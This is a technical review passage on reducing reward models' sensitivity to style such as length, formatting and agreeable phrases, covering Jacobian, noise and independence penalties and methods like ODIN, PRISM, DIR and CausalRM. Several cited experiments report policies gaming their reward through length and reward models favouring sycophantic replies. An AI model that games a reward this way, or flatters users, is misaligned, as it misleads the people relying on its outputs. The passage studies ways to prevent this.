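### From handwritten digits to the matching principle

The idea dates from *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991), which aimed to make a digit recogniser ignore small rotations and shifts. Rotating an image through a range of angles traces a curve in the space of all images, and the tangent to that curve is the nuisance direction. *Tangent Prop* computed this tangent by rotating the image slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. It then penalised the derivative of the network's output along the tangent.

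The alternative was to train on distorted copies of each image. In a small curve-fitting task, training on extra points took about 8,000 passes through the data to become stable, compared with 1,300 when using the penalty. Each pass was also slower, so the penalty was about ten times faster overall. The extra points were so similar to the originals that each added little information.

The original method penalised the squared difference between the actual derivative and a desired one, which could be nonzero and could vary from example to example. This would suit a feature such as conciseness, whose right effect on the score depends on the prompt. Simard and colleagues set the desired derivative to zero for invariance, and later work on nuisances has mostly done the same.

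Random noise can produce a similar penalty without any explicit derivative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network f trained to predict a target t with squared error, while small random noise ξ disturbs its input. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance η² in every direction. Expanding f around h and averaging over the noise gives

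$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(h+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx \tfrac12\,(f(h)-t)^2 + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\|J(h)\|^2 + \text{a curvature term}.$$

The curvature term contains the prediction error f(h) − t. Near the minimum, the network predicts the average target for each input, so these errors average to zero and the term vanishes, leaving an isotropic penalty. For a linear model f(h) = w·h, the Jacobian is w and the penalty is the squared size of the weights, as in ridge regression. If the noise has covariance Σ′, the same calculation gives a penalty of ½Tr(JᵀJΣ′), so adding noise along chosen directions penalises sensitivity along those directions.

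Bishop's result for classification losses carries over to preference training, but the noise penalises style sensitivity in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the reward model's predicted probability for the chosen response. That factor is 0.25 when the two responses score equally and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Noise therefore does little to correct style sensitivity on pairs where the model is already confident, whereas the explicit penalty applies equally to all pairs.

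Rajput's *The Matching Principle* is about how to choose Σ′. Let Δ be the displacement that a real nuisance causes in h, such as the difference between a plain response and its bulleted version, and let Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ], averaged over such displacements. For small displacements, the mean squared change in the output is Tr(JᵀJΣ_task), apart from higher-order terms. A penalty is matched if Σ′ = Σ_task, and it then penalises the changes that real nuisances would cause. Rajput acknowledges that the link between noise, data augmentation and tangent penalties is old. He adds the question of what happens when Σ′ and Σ_task differ.

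Estimating the penalty doesn't require computing the full Jacobian. Rajput's program draws four random displacements with covariance Σ′, runs the original and displaced inputs through the network, and averages the squared differences between the outputs. The program can also rescale the penalty so that it never exceeds a fixed multiple of the task loss, which replaces the search for a good λ. With a multiple of 0.3, the penalty makes up at most 23% of the total loss.

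Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) note in *Invariant Backpropagation* that tangent propagation takes longer as directions are added, and that five image transformations made training six times as long. They proposed penalising the derivative of the loss instead. The loss is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivatives along every direction. The same is true of a reward, although training must then differentiate through that backward pass.

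### Text has no small steps

The smallest possible extension to a response is one whole token, so its length can't vary smoothly the way an image's rotation can. The score is defined only for complete sequences of tokens, so it has no derivative with respect to the text itself.

The network's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and the score has derivatives with respect to those numbers. However, a point between two embeddings usually corresponds to no text, so a reward could be flat at such points and still change when the text is edited. Length poses a further difficulty because lengthening a response adds embeddings, which moves the input into a space with more dimensions rather than along a vector in the original space.

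Activations deeper in the network avoid that difficulty because the activation vector at the last token has the same number of dimensions whatever the length of the response. Researchers can therefore subtract the vector for one version of a response from the vector for another. They can use the average of many such differences as the nuisance direction, or penalise the few directions that account for most of the variation among them. A penalty applied at this layer constrains only the later layers. If training also changes the earlier layers, the activations change and researchers need to estimate the direction again.

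Finite differences need no direction at all. Given a counterfactual pair, two responses y and y′ meant to differ only in style, training can penalise the squared gap between their scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y') - r(x,y))^2\big].$$

For a small edit this is nearly (JΔ)², so the average approximates the trace penalty with Σ′ = E[ΔΔᵀ]. The two measures can disagree for larger edits, such as removing all the Markdown from a response. Suppose a reward gives a bonus to any response with a list, but no extra bonus for a second list. Its slope is close to zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian penalty is small despite the bias, while the finite difference includes the whole bonus.

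Labelling the edited pair as a tie has almost the same effect. The Bradley-Terry loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, which is about 0.693 + g²/8 for a small score gap g. A developer who adds tied pairs is therefore already using a finite-difference penalty, and its strength depends on the number of pairs.

### A worked example

Consider a reward with only two inputs, quality and length, and a weight for each. The Jacobian of this linear reward is its weight vector w. Let v = (1.0, 0.6) be the weights that ordinary training would produce, with the first number for quality and the second for length. As a simple stand-in for the task loss, take half the squared distance between w and v. Training with the penalty then minimises

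$$\tfrac12\,\|w - v\|^2 + \lambda\, w^\top \Sigma' w.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives w − v + 2λΣ′w = 0, and therefore

$$w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1} v,$$

where I is the identity matrix. This is the formula on which Rajput's theorems rest.

Let λ = 2. A penalty on length alone puts 1 in the length position of Σ′ and 0 elsewhere. This penalty leaves the quality weight at 1.0 and divides the length weight by 1 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 5, which gives 0.12. An isotropic penalty with the same trace puts ½ in both positions, so it divides both weights by 3.

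Now compare two answers. The better one leads by 0.3 in quality but is shorter by 1.

| Penalty | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Score lead of the better answer | Predicted chance that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 43% |
| Length only | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.18 | 54% |
| Isotropic, equal trace | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 48% |

Without a penalty, the reward ranks the worse answer first. The length penalty reverses this order, as it would at any λ above 0.5. The isotropic penalty narrows the gap but keeps the wrong order. It preserves the order of every pair because it divides all the weights by the same number, so best-of-N sampling would pick the same responses as it would without a penalty. In reinforcement learning, dividing the reward by three has the same effect as tripling the coefficient β of the KL penalty, so the policy moves less but towards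 the same responses.

The usual measure of success does not show this difference. Rajput judges a penalty by drift, the mean squared change that the nuisance causes. Here the drift from length, for a nuisance of unit size, is the squared length weight. It falls from 0.36 to 0.014 under the length penalty (a 96% reduction) and to 0.04 under the isotropic penalty (89%). By this measure the isotropic penalty is nearly as good, although it has corrected no decisions. The later version of Rajput's paper recommends isotropic penalties as the default when the directions are unknown, because they reduce drift at every λ above zero. Reducing drift is not a sufficient reason to choose a penalty for a reward model, which has to rank responses.

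The example favours the directional penalty because it assumes the penalised direction is exactly length. Penalising a direction that pointed partly towards quality would also reduce the weight on quality. The example also treats the network as linear. In a real network, an isotropic penalty need not shrink everything by the same factor, and it can change rankings.

### What happens to a direction the penalty misses

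Responses vary in style along many directions, and a developer will probably not name all of them. Rajput's coverage theorem describes the consequence. The range of a matrix such as Σ′ is the set of directions it covers, including all combinations of them. The theorem concerns the drift wᵀΣ_task w of the linear model above as λ grows without limit. It falls to zero for every starting vector v in the range of Σ_task if and only if the range of Σ′ contains the range of Σ_task. Otherwise, some starting vectors leave a floor,

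$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty} w^\top \Sigma_{\text{task}}\, w = \big\|\Sigma_{\text{task}}^{1/2}\,\Pi v\big\|^2,$$

where Π keeps only the part of v that Σ′ does not penalise.

This follows from the formula for w, which divides the original weight along a direction by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is the penalty's weight on that direction. The divisor grows with λ when μ is positive and stays at 1 when μ = 0.

Suppose the reward in the example also has a weight of 0.4 on bold text, and the developer penalises only length. The weight on bold text stays at 0.4 however large λ is, so an answer that is 0.3 worse in quality but has one more unit of bold text still scores 0.1 higher.

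How the penalty is divided among the directions it covers matters much less. Once every nuisance direction has some weight, drift falls in proportion to 1/λ², and a poor allocation changes the drift only by a constant factor. Leaving out a kind of style is therefore a bigger concern than choosing the exact weight for each. Rajput also points out that a model can show no sensitivity to any tested style and still be sensitive to an untested one.

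The theorem gives the directions a penalty must include, but not those it must leave out. An isotropic penalty satisfies the condition because it covers every direction, but it also drives the weight on quality to zero as λ grows. The reward keeps its weight on quality intact only if the penalised directions don't affect the intended label.

Real data can produce a worse outcome than the floor because its features can be correlated, whereas the simple stand-in for the task loss treats them as uncorrelated. Suppose length and bold text have a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, and the unpenalised model puts a weight of 0.6 on length and 0 on bold text. If the task loss is the squared prediction error on that data, a length penalty with λ = 2 cuts the length weight to 0.09 but raises the bold text weight to 0.25, because bold text predicts length and so recovers some of the lost fit.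 The penalty has therefore created a new bias. Penalising bold text too would prevent this, at least until training shifted weight to another correlated feature.

These results hold exactly only for linear models. The first version of Rajput's paper extended the coverage result to deep networks at the global minimum of the loss, under four assumptions, but left open whether training reaches that minimum. The later version proves the theorem only for linear models and treats deep networks as an empirical question. It also notes that the floor may not be visible at moderate values of λ, so a run in which an incomplete penalty seems to work is weak evidence of coverage.

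A low total sensitivity does not show that a model handles nuisances well. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training, which uses the perturbation that harms the model most, cut the overall size of the Jacobian from 34.6 to 3.0. But it suppressed the worst direction and left the others unconstrained, and the classes became harder to separate, with the ratio of distances within classes to distances between them rising from 1.09 to 1.35. An isotropic penalty reduced the Jacobian only to 8.1 but lowered the ratio to 0.90.

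### The price of ignoring a feature that predicts the label

If annotators favour long answers, a model trained only to predict their choices cannot be insensitive to length. The same paper by Rajput proves a version of this for a simple case. Let s be the signal, n the nuisance and ε random noise, and let the label be

$$y = w_s \cdot s + \rho\; w_n \cdot n + \varepsilon.$$

The number ρ is the strength with which the nuisance affects the label. The model consists of an encoder φ, which computes a representation, and a final part that can magnify changes by at most a factor L. If the model minimises the mean squared error, then

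$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|J_\phi\|^2\big] \ge C\,\frac{\rho^2}{L^2},$$

where C is a positive constant that depends only on the data distribution. A larger network or more data will not lower this floor.

The proof first shows that the best predictor must have a slope of about ρ in n, because a predictor that ignores n has an error at least ρ² above the minimum. The final part can multiply the encoder's slope by at most L, so the encoder's slope must be at least ρ/L. Squaring this gives the bound.

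The theorem gives a floor only if the nuisance affects the label directly. If annotators choose the longer of two answers with the same facts, length has a direct effect and the floor applies. If they choose long answers only because those contain more facts, length doesn't help predict the choice once the model knows the facts, and the theorem gives no floor. A trained reward model may still rely on length in this second case, because length is easier to learn than the number of facts. That sensitivity is a failure of learning, and a penalty can remove it without making the best achievable fit worse.

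In the second case, removing the sensitivity must worsen the fit, but only slightly if the nuisance is weak. Rajput shows that the fit worsens by an amount at most of order ρ². In the worked example, with features of unit variance, ρ for length is 0.6. Ignoring length would add 0.36 to the mean squared error, and the penalty with λ = 2 adds 0.23.

The same square law holds approximately for preference labels. Removing the score gap of 0.4 that fits a 60% preference for longer responses raises the average loss by only 0.02. Removing a gap twice as large, which fits a 69% preference, raises it by about 0.076, nearly four times as much. But a policy responds exponentially to a style bonus, so even the smaller gap can shift its outputs strongly. A developer who penalises the right direction can therefore remove a bias that has a large effect on the policy with only a small loss of fit.

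### Preference training with Qwen2.5-7B

There is little evidence that this works for scalar reward models. The closest test is one block of experiments in the first version of Rajput's *The Matching Principle*, from May 2026, which used the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The later version puts preference and style objectives outside the paper's scope.

To estimate the style directions, Rajput produced six rewrites for each of 96 prompts: verbose, confident, bulleted, sycophantic, hedged and short. The differences between Qwen's activations for these versions gave a Σ′ covering 128 directions. He then trained a small two-layer network to score responses from Qwen's activations. Qwen itself stayed fixed, so this is a reward model only in a limited sense.

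The main test had 52 probes, each pairing an honest correction with a sycophantic reply of similar length that agreed with a user's false belief. In one probe, the user claims that antibiotics are great for treating flu. Besides the penalty on style directions, Rajput tried an isotropic penalty and a control that penalised directions associated with content.

| Penalty | Probes on which the model preferred the sycophantic reply | Sensitivity to style | Sensitivity to content | Content ÷ style |
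|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 52 (38.5%) | 2.20 | 5.74 | 2.6 |
| Style directions | 7 of 52 (13.5%) | 0.80 | 2.53 | 3.1 |
| Content directions | 12 of 52 (23.1%) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| Isotropic | 3 of 52 (5.8%) | 1.68 | 4.53 | 2.7 |

The style penalty clearly reduced sycophancy compared with no penalty. It did not beat the isotropic penalty, which had the lowest sycophancy rate, though the gap of four probes between the two could easily be chance. The isotropic penalty also had the highest accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 65.4% against 54.8% for the style penalty. Rajput's rule for these experiments is that a matched penalty must beat both controls, and that beating only the wrong-direction control is inconclusive, so the style penalty does not pass on sycophancy.

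Rajput argues that the style penalty was more selective because it had the best ratio of content to style sensitivity. In his table, however, the control that penalised content has the highest ratio, even though it removed 87% of the sensitivity to content, so the ratio is a poor measure of selectivity. The style penalty reduced sensitivity to style by 63% and to content by 56%, which suggests that its 128 directions overlapped heavily with content.

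The isotropic penalty raised the average margin between honest and sycophantic replies from 0.84 to 5.94, compared with 2.49 under the style penalty. The linear example does not predict this increase, since uniform shrinkage would have reduced the margin and left every preference unchanged. In a nonlinear network trained for 20 epochs, an isotropic penalty may work mainly by preventing overfitting.

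A second experiment trained Qwen without a reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on preference pairs. Training made one pass through 240 pairs. Rajput measured how far apart the six rewrites of a prompt lay in activation space, relative to the distance between prompts. Ordinary DPO raised this index from 1.85 to 2.41. It ended at 1.84 with the style penalty, 2.05 with the isotropic penalty and 2.35 with the content penalty.

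Here the matched penalty did best overall, but mostly because it gave the smallest shift for verbose rewrites. The isotropic penalty gave smaller shifts for confident, bulleted, sycophantic and hedged ones. For bulleted rewrites, the shift was larger under the style penalty (0.36) than under ordinary DPO (0.31). Rajput explains that styles outside the estimated directions need not improve, but this is hard to reconcile with bulleted rewrites being among the six kinds used to estimate those directions. The experiment measured only activations, not whether the trained policy wrote any differently.

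Neither experiment measured a preference for length or Markdown on a benchmark such as RM-Bench, and neither optimised a policy against the penalised reward.

Another experiment in the same version gives clearer results on tokens, though it doesn't test preferences. CodeBERT, a small model for program code, classified whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Variable names are irrelevant to this task because renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. On code with renamed variables, balanced accuracy was 77.3% for the ordinary model, 87.3% with a penalty on variable names, and 68.8% with a penalty on the language's keywords, which do carry meaning. However, the model with the variable-name penalty had also trained on renamed code, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

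### Targeted penalties on images

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, provide the clearest evidence that the choice of direction matters. They trained an image classifier jointly with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and set it up to encourage each number to represent a separate property. The classifier took these numbers as input. Throughout training, they added noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label, and penalised the classifier for changing its output. They showed, with a calculation like Bishop's, that for small noise this training method is equivalent to a directional Jacobian penalty plus a curvature term. Each direction's weight is its squared correlation with the label.

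The main test used coloured handwritten digits. The classifier had to separate low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and only 10% in the test. An ordinary classifier relied on colour and got about 10% of the test images right. With targeted noise, accuracy rose to between 65% and 70%. Spreading the same noise equally over all the numbers brought no improvement, much as one would expect from the worked example.

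The method worked only when the autoencoder had separated colour from shape. When Pal and colleagues weakened the setting that encourages separation, the correlation with the label became spread over many numbers and accuracy fell back to about 10%. When colour carried no information, the penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, from 74% to 69%.

Gains on realistic images varied. On photographs of birds, where the background predicts the species, the researchers trained only on images whose background matched the species. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 31%. With features from a pretrained network and ordinary training data, it rose from 73% to 87%, but a simpler method that gives more weight to misclassified examples did almost as well. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, the gain was 1.6 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

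This method picks directions by assuming that the features most strongly correlated with the label are shortcuts. That was true of the coloured digits by construction, but in good preference data the strongest predictor of the label should be quality. Applied to a reward model, the method could therefore penalise sensitivity to quality itself. Only the targeted penalty is suitable for reward models, and a developer would have to choose the directions another way.

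### A reward with a nuisance subspace projected out

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, use Jacobians in the reward for a reasoning model, which does not come from human preferences. Most of the reward measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer. The rest measures how strongly the prompt influences the model's written reasoning and how strongly both influence the answer. They estimate each influence by differentiating the log-probability of the later text with respect to the token embeddings of the earlier text.

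These raw derivatives also respond to length, formatting and word frequency, so the researchers shuffled the tokens of the earlier text, which destroys its meaning but preserves its length and vocabulary, and computed the derivatives again. They repeated this four times, averaged the results, and took the main directions of the average as the nuisance subspace. They then removed the part of the original Jacobian that lay in that subspace. This is a projection applied to a reward signal, not a penalty that makes a trained reward model less sensitive.

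Training Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the raw Jacobian reward raised average response length to the limit of 2,048 tokens. With the projected reward, length stayed well below the limit, but this only fixed a problem that the raw Jacobian reward had created. On Llama-3-8B, responses after training with the projected reward were about as long as those from a model trained only on the match with reference answers.

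Accuracy did improve over that simpler reward. For Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 43.8% to 49.4%, with another language model judging the answers. The gain depended on keeping all three influence measures. When Wang and colleagues removed any one of them and slightly increased the weight on matching the reference, average accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%, below the untrained model's 43.6%, and the policy again learned to earn reward through length.

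## Penalising statistical dependence between reward and style

An independence penalty limits how closely scores and a style attribute vary together across many responses, whereas a directional penalty limits how much the score changes when a response moves in a chosen direction. The independence penalty requires only a measurement of the attribute, such as a word count, for each training response. It needs no derivatives, nuisance direction or rewritten responses, so it is convenient for length, which cannot vary in small steps. However, a reward can pass a test of independence and still change with style.

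### Dependence and sensitivity

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt. Each contains one or two paragraphs of facts and either no padding or one paragraph of it. Three reward models score the answers. Reward A counts the paragraphs of facts, reward B adds a point for padding and subtracts one for each paragraph of facts, and reward C does the opposite of B.

| Answer | Length | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
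|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of facts, no padding | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 of facts, 1 of padding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of facts, no padding | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 of facts, 1 of padding | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Correlation with length** | | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of adding padding** | | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Padding does not affect reward A's scores, but they correlate strongly with length because the better answers are longer. Reward B's scores do not correlate with length, although adding padding raises every score and adding facts lowers it. A penalty on correlation with length would therefore penalise A but not B.

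The preference loss would normally rule out B, since people like facts, but it would not lead back to A. If a reward gives a points per paragraph of facts and b points per paragraph of padding, its covariance with length is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{facts}) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{padding}).$$

The two variances are equal here, so the covariance is zero only if b = −a. A reward that credits facts must therefore deduct equally for padding, as C does. Complete decorrelation thus makes the reward penalise padding instead of being insensitive to it. If every answer contained the same facts, the first term would vanish and zero correlation would mean zero sensitivity, but this does not hold when style and substance occur together.

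Researchers who show that a correction has lowered the correlation between reward and style therefore also need evidence from edited responses or from a benchmark such as RM-Bench, which varies style while holding correctness fixed.

### ODIN's two heads

The simplest independence penalty adds the absolute value or the square of the Pearson correlation between reward and a style feature to the preference loss. This correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Chen and colleagues built the idea into the architecture of ODIN in 2024. Its network ends in two linear heads, small output layers that use the same internal features. One head represents quality and the other length. According to Wang and colleagues in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, only the quality head supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models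 with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) class ODIN among methods that penalise the Pearson correlation between reward and length.

When annotators chose some responses for their length, a penalty on a single reward score makes the model fit their choices less well. The second head, which scores length, addresses this problem because it can account for those choices during training. The developer then discards it. The design handles one attribute, and its penalty detects only linear relationships.

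### Comparing scores across bins of length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* replaces the correlation with a comparison of whole distributions. Wang and colleagues sort responses into M bins by the attribute, for instance from shortest to longest. They then compare the rewards in every pair of bins using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, and minimise

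$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. The squared discrepancy between distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

with a and a′ drawn from P, and b and b′ from Q. The kernel k measures similarity: it is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the distributions match, the three terms cancel.

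Suppose every short response scores 1, while half the long ones score 0 and half score 2. Both groups average 1, so the correlation between score and length is zero. But with the kernel k(a, b) = e^(−(a−b)²/2), the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the two score distributions is about 0.35, and training with a penalty on it would push them together.

For length, the team trained reward models from Llama-3 8B on the Alpaca preference data, using 10, 20 or 30 bins and several penalty strengths, and then trained policies with PPO. They compared 60 policies from the MMD version of the penalty with 56 baseline policies, many of which used an explicit deduction for length during PPO. In the paper's plots, the MMD policies had higher win rates on average, and their best runs formed a better frontier. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, stronger penalties led to shorter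 top-ranked responses. This confirms that the penalty shifts preferences away from length, but does not show that the strongest penalties left the models neutral rather than biased towards short responses.

A test with a planted phrase gives clearer results. The phrase "Yes, you are right." began the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. After PPO, the researchers drew 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

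| Reward model | Prompts for which every response contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% |
| MMD penalty across all responses | 62.6% |
| MMD penalty within chosen and within rejected responses | 19.8% |

The user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore measures a verbal habit more than a willingness to flatter, although the paper presents it as a test of sycophancy. The researchers had trained the starting policy on the chosen responses, which taught it the habit and makes the fall to 20% more impressive.

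None of these experiments tested whether a response's score stays the same when its style is edited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence alone does not guarantee this.

### PRISM and several attributes at once

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several attributes together. Their method, PRISM, measures length and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words) with simple scripts. GPT-4o rates other attributes from 0 to 10, including sycophancy, tone, creativity and helpfulness. Writing φ_j for the j-th measurement and Δr for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

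$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1N\sum \log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho(r,\phi_j)^2,$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(\phi_j(y^+)-\phi_j(y^-)\big)^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

K is a weighted measure of how similar the two responses are in style. The weights α_j sum to one, and ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls as the measurements diverge. In the last term of the loss, ρ is the Pearson correlation within a training batch.

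The theory behind K treats style edits as a mathematical group of transformations. It averages over all of them to get a similarity that no such edit can change. The training program uses the measured attributes instead of computing that average.

The first term, the "group-invariant kernel", pushes the model towards a slightly wider margin on pairs that are alike in style, which gives those pairs more influence. Despite its name, it does not penalise dependence between reward and style, because K does not depend on the reward. Its effect is also small, since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 during training. At a score gap of zero, the strength of the training step on a pair is σ(λ₁K), which ranges from 0.500 for very different styles to 0.525 for identical ones, a difference of 5%.

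Most of the decorrelation must therefore come from the second term, which is linear. Its weight, λ₂, also peaks at 0.1, so a correlation of 0.5 with one attribute adds at most 0.025 to the loss. This is small, but a model lowers its loss by a comparable amount, 0.02, when it fits a 60% preference for longer responses.

Ye and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on about 796,000 pairs from eight public datasets. PRISM averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model from the project that assembled the data. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best other model listed. They also report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy, whereas a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length.

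On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 90.6% on the Easy split but only 46.9% on the Hard split, where the correct response has the plainer style. This 44-point gap is slightly wider than the 42-point gap of the 2024 Skywork model, which had no such penalty. Style therefore still affects which response PRISM scores higher, even though its scores may hardly correlate with length across the benchmark.

These findings are compatible. Scores on RM-Bench differ between prompts for many reasons. If prompts that call for long answers tend to receive low scores, that pattern can cancel a preference for the longer response to each prompt. The responses in many Hard pairs also differ in their use of Markdown, which PRISM did not measure, and this omission may explain part of the gap.

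In their policy tests, Ye and colleagues used PRISM with 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, both for best-of-8 sampling and to label pairs for DPO. Their plots for AlpacaEval 2 show higher win rates with PRISM than with a standard reward model or ODIN, with answers of moderate length.

### DIR and relative attributes

Li and colleagues measure dependence with mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it captures nonlinear dependence as well as linear. Their method, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models (DIR), compares the attribute between the two responses in a pair instead of using its absolute value. For length, the label b is 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise.

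Each training step has two parts:

1. A small classifier q learns to predict b from H, the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses.
2. The reward model lowers its preference loss while also changing H so that the classifier's predictions become uninformative.

The second part minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i) - \frac1B\sum_j \log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big],$$

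where B is the number of pairs in the batch. The bracket compares the probability that the classifier gives to a pair's own label with the probability it gives to labels from the whole batch. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The first term is then −0.11 and the second −1.20, so the penalty is 1.10 before weighting by λ. If the classifier can only guess, both terms are −0.69 and the penalty is zero.

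When q is accurate, the bracket is an upper bound on the mutual information between H and b, which is at least as large as the mutual information between the predicted preference and b. Driving the bracket to zero would therefore make the predicted preference independent of b, but, like Rajput's penalty on the representation, this is stricter than necessary.

For length, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs. Rejected responses in these data were longer on average, yet the standard model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest among the methods they compared, but most of it remained.

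A second experiment relates this to benchmark accuracy. The team trained on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, after planting an agreeable opening phrase in 40% of the examples. In 70% of those examples, the phrase was in the chosen response.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.481 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 |
| DIR, length only | 0.424 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 |
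| DIR, length and phrase | 0.445 | 88.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 |

Penalising length narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard from 49 to 44 points with almost no loss on Easy. Adding the second penalty narrowed the gap further, to 41 points, but slightly raised the correlation, so the model with the lowest correlation was not the one least affected by style.

DIR worked much better on formatting. The researchers took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added a small share in which bold text or a list always won. The standard model then favoured the bold version of a response in 89% of test pairs and the list version in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52%. The test measures sensitivity directly because it compares versions of the same response. Average accuracy on four subsets of RewardBench rose from 84.5% to 88.7%, although accuracy on one subset fell from 98.3%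 to 93.0%.

PPO with the DIR reward model, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raised average accuracy on nine tests from 62.8% to 66.2%, a larger gain than with any other reward model compared. About three quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. Most of the other reward models also produced large gains on TriviaQA. On the other eight tests, the average gain was 0.9 points. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR policy won 54.3% of comparisons with the starting model, and its answers averaged 679 tokens, down from 754.

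### CausalRM and a divided representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate style from substance without measuring any attribute. Their CausalRM divides the network's final representation h into a causal part z_c of 128 numbers and a non-causal part z_n of 512. The reward is a linear function of z_c alone. The reward model minimises

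$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_n\,\mathrm{KL}_n + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The two KL terms limit how much information each part carries. The reconstruction term requires the parts together to retain enough information to rebuild h as ĥ. The last term involves an adversary, a small output layer trained with loss L_adv to predict people's choices from z_n. A gradient reversal layer flips the adversary's training signal before it reaches the rest of the network, which therefore learns to prevent that prediction.

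Nothing in this loss identifies length or tone as a nuisance. The adversary removes from z_n whatever predicts people's choices. If people favoured long responses, length would predict their choices and so belong in z_c, which determines the reward. Only the limit on information in z_c counteracts this. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors can be recovered, but the proof assumes data from environments in which the spurious features vary and a representation that is the same in all of them. The training loss has no term that compares environments.

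The experiments nevertheless went well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data. They also ran ODIN and the MMD penalty on the same tasks, specifying for each which attribute to control.

| Reward model | Maths accuracy, familiar tests | Maths accuracy, new tests | Spread of reward across lengths | Dialogue accuracy with planted phrase |
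|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | – | 59.2 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 0.12 | 66.7 |
| MMD | 69.3 | 83.6 | 0.09 | 67.1 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 0.03 | 70.6 |

The spread is the standard deviation of average normalised reward across length bands, using only correct solutions. Because it holds correctness fixed, this measure is more informative than an overall correlation, though length may still reflect problem difficulty. The baseline reward models here favoured shorter solutions, so the correction ran in the opposite direction from usual.

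For the last column, the team put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses. The standard model lost 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

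That result is hard to explain from the loss, since such a strong predictor of the choices should end up in z_c. Removing the adversary, however, raised the spread across lengths on the mathematics task from 0.03 to 0.13. CausalRM's developers made the comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

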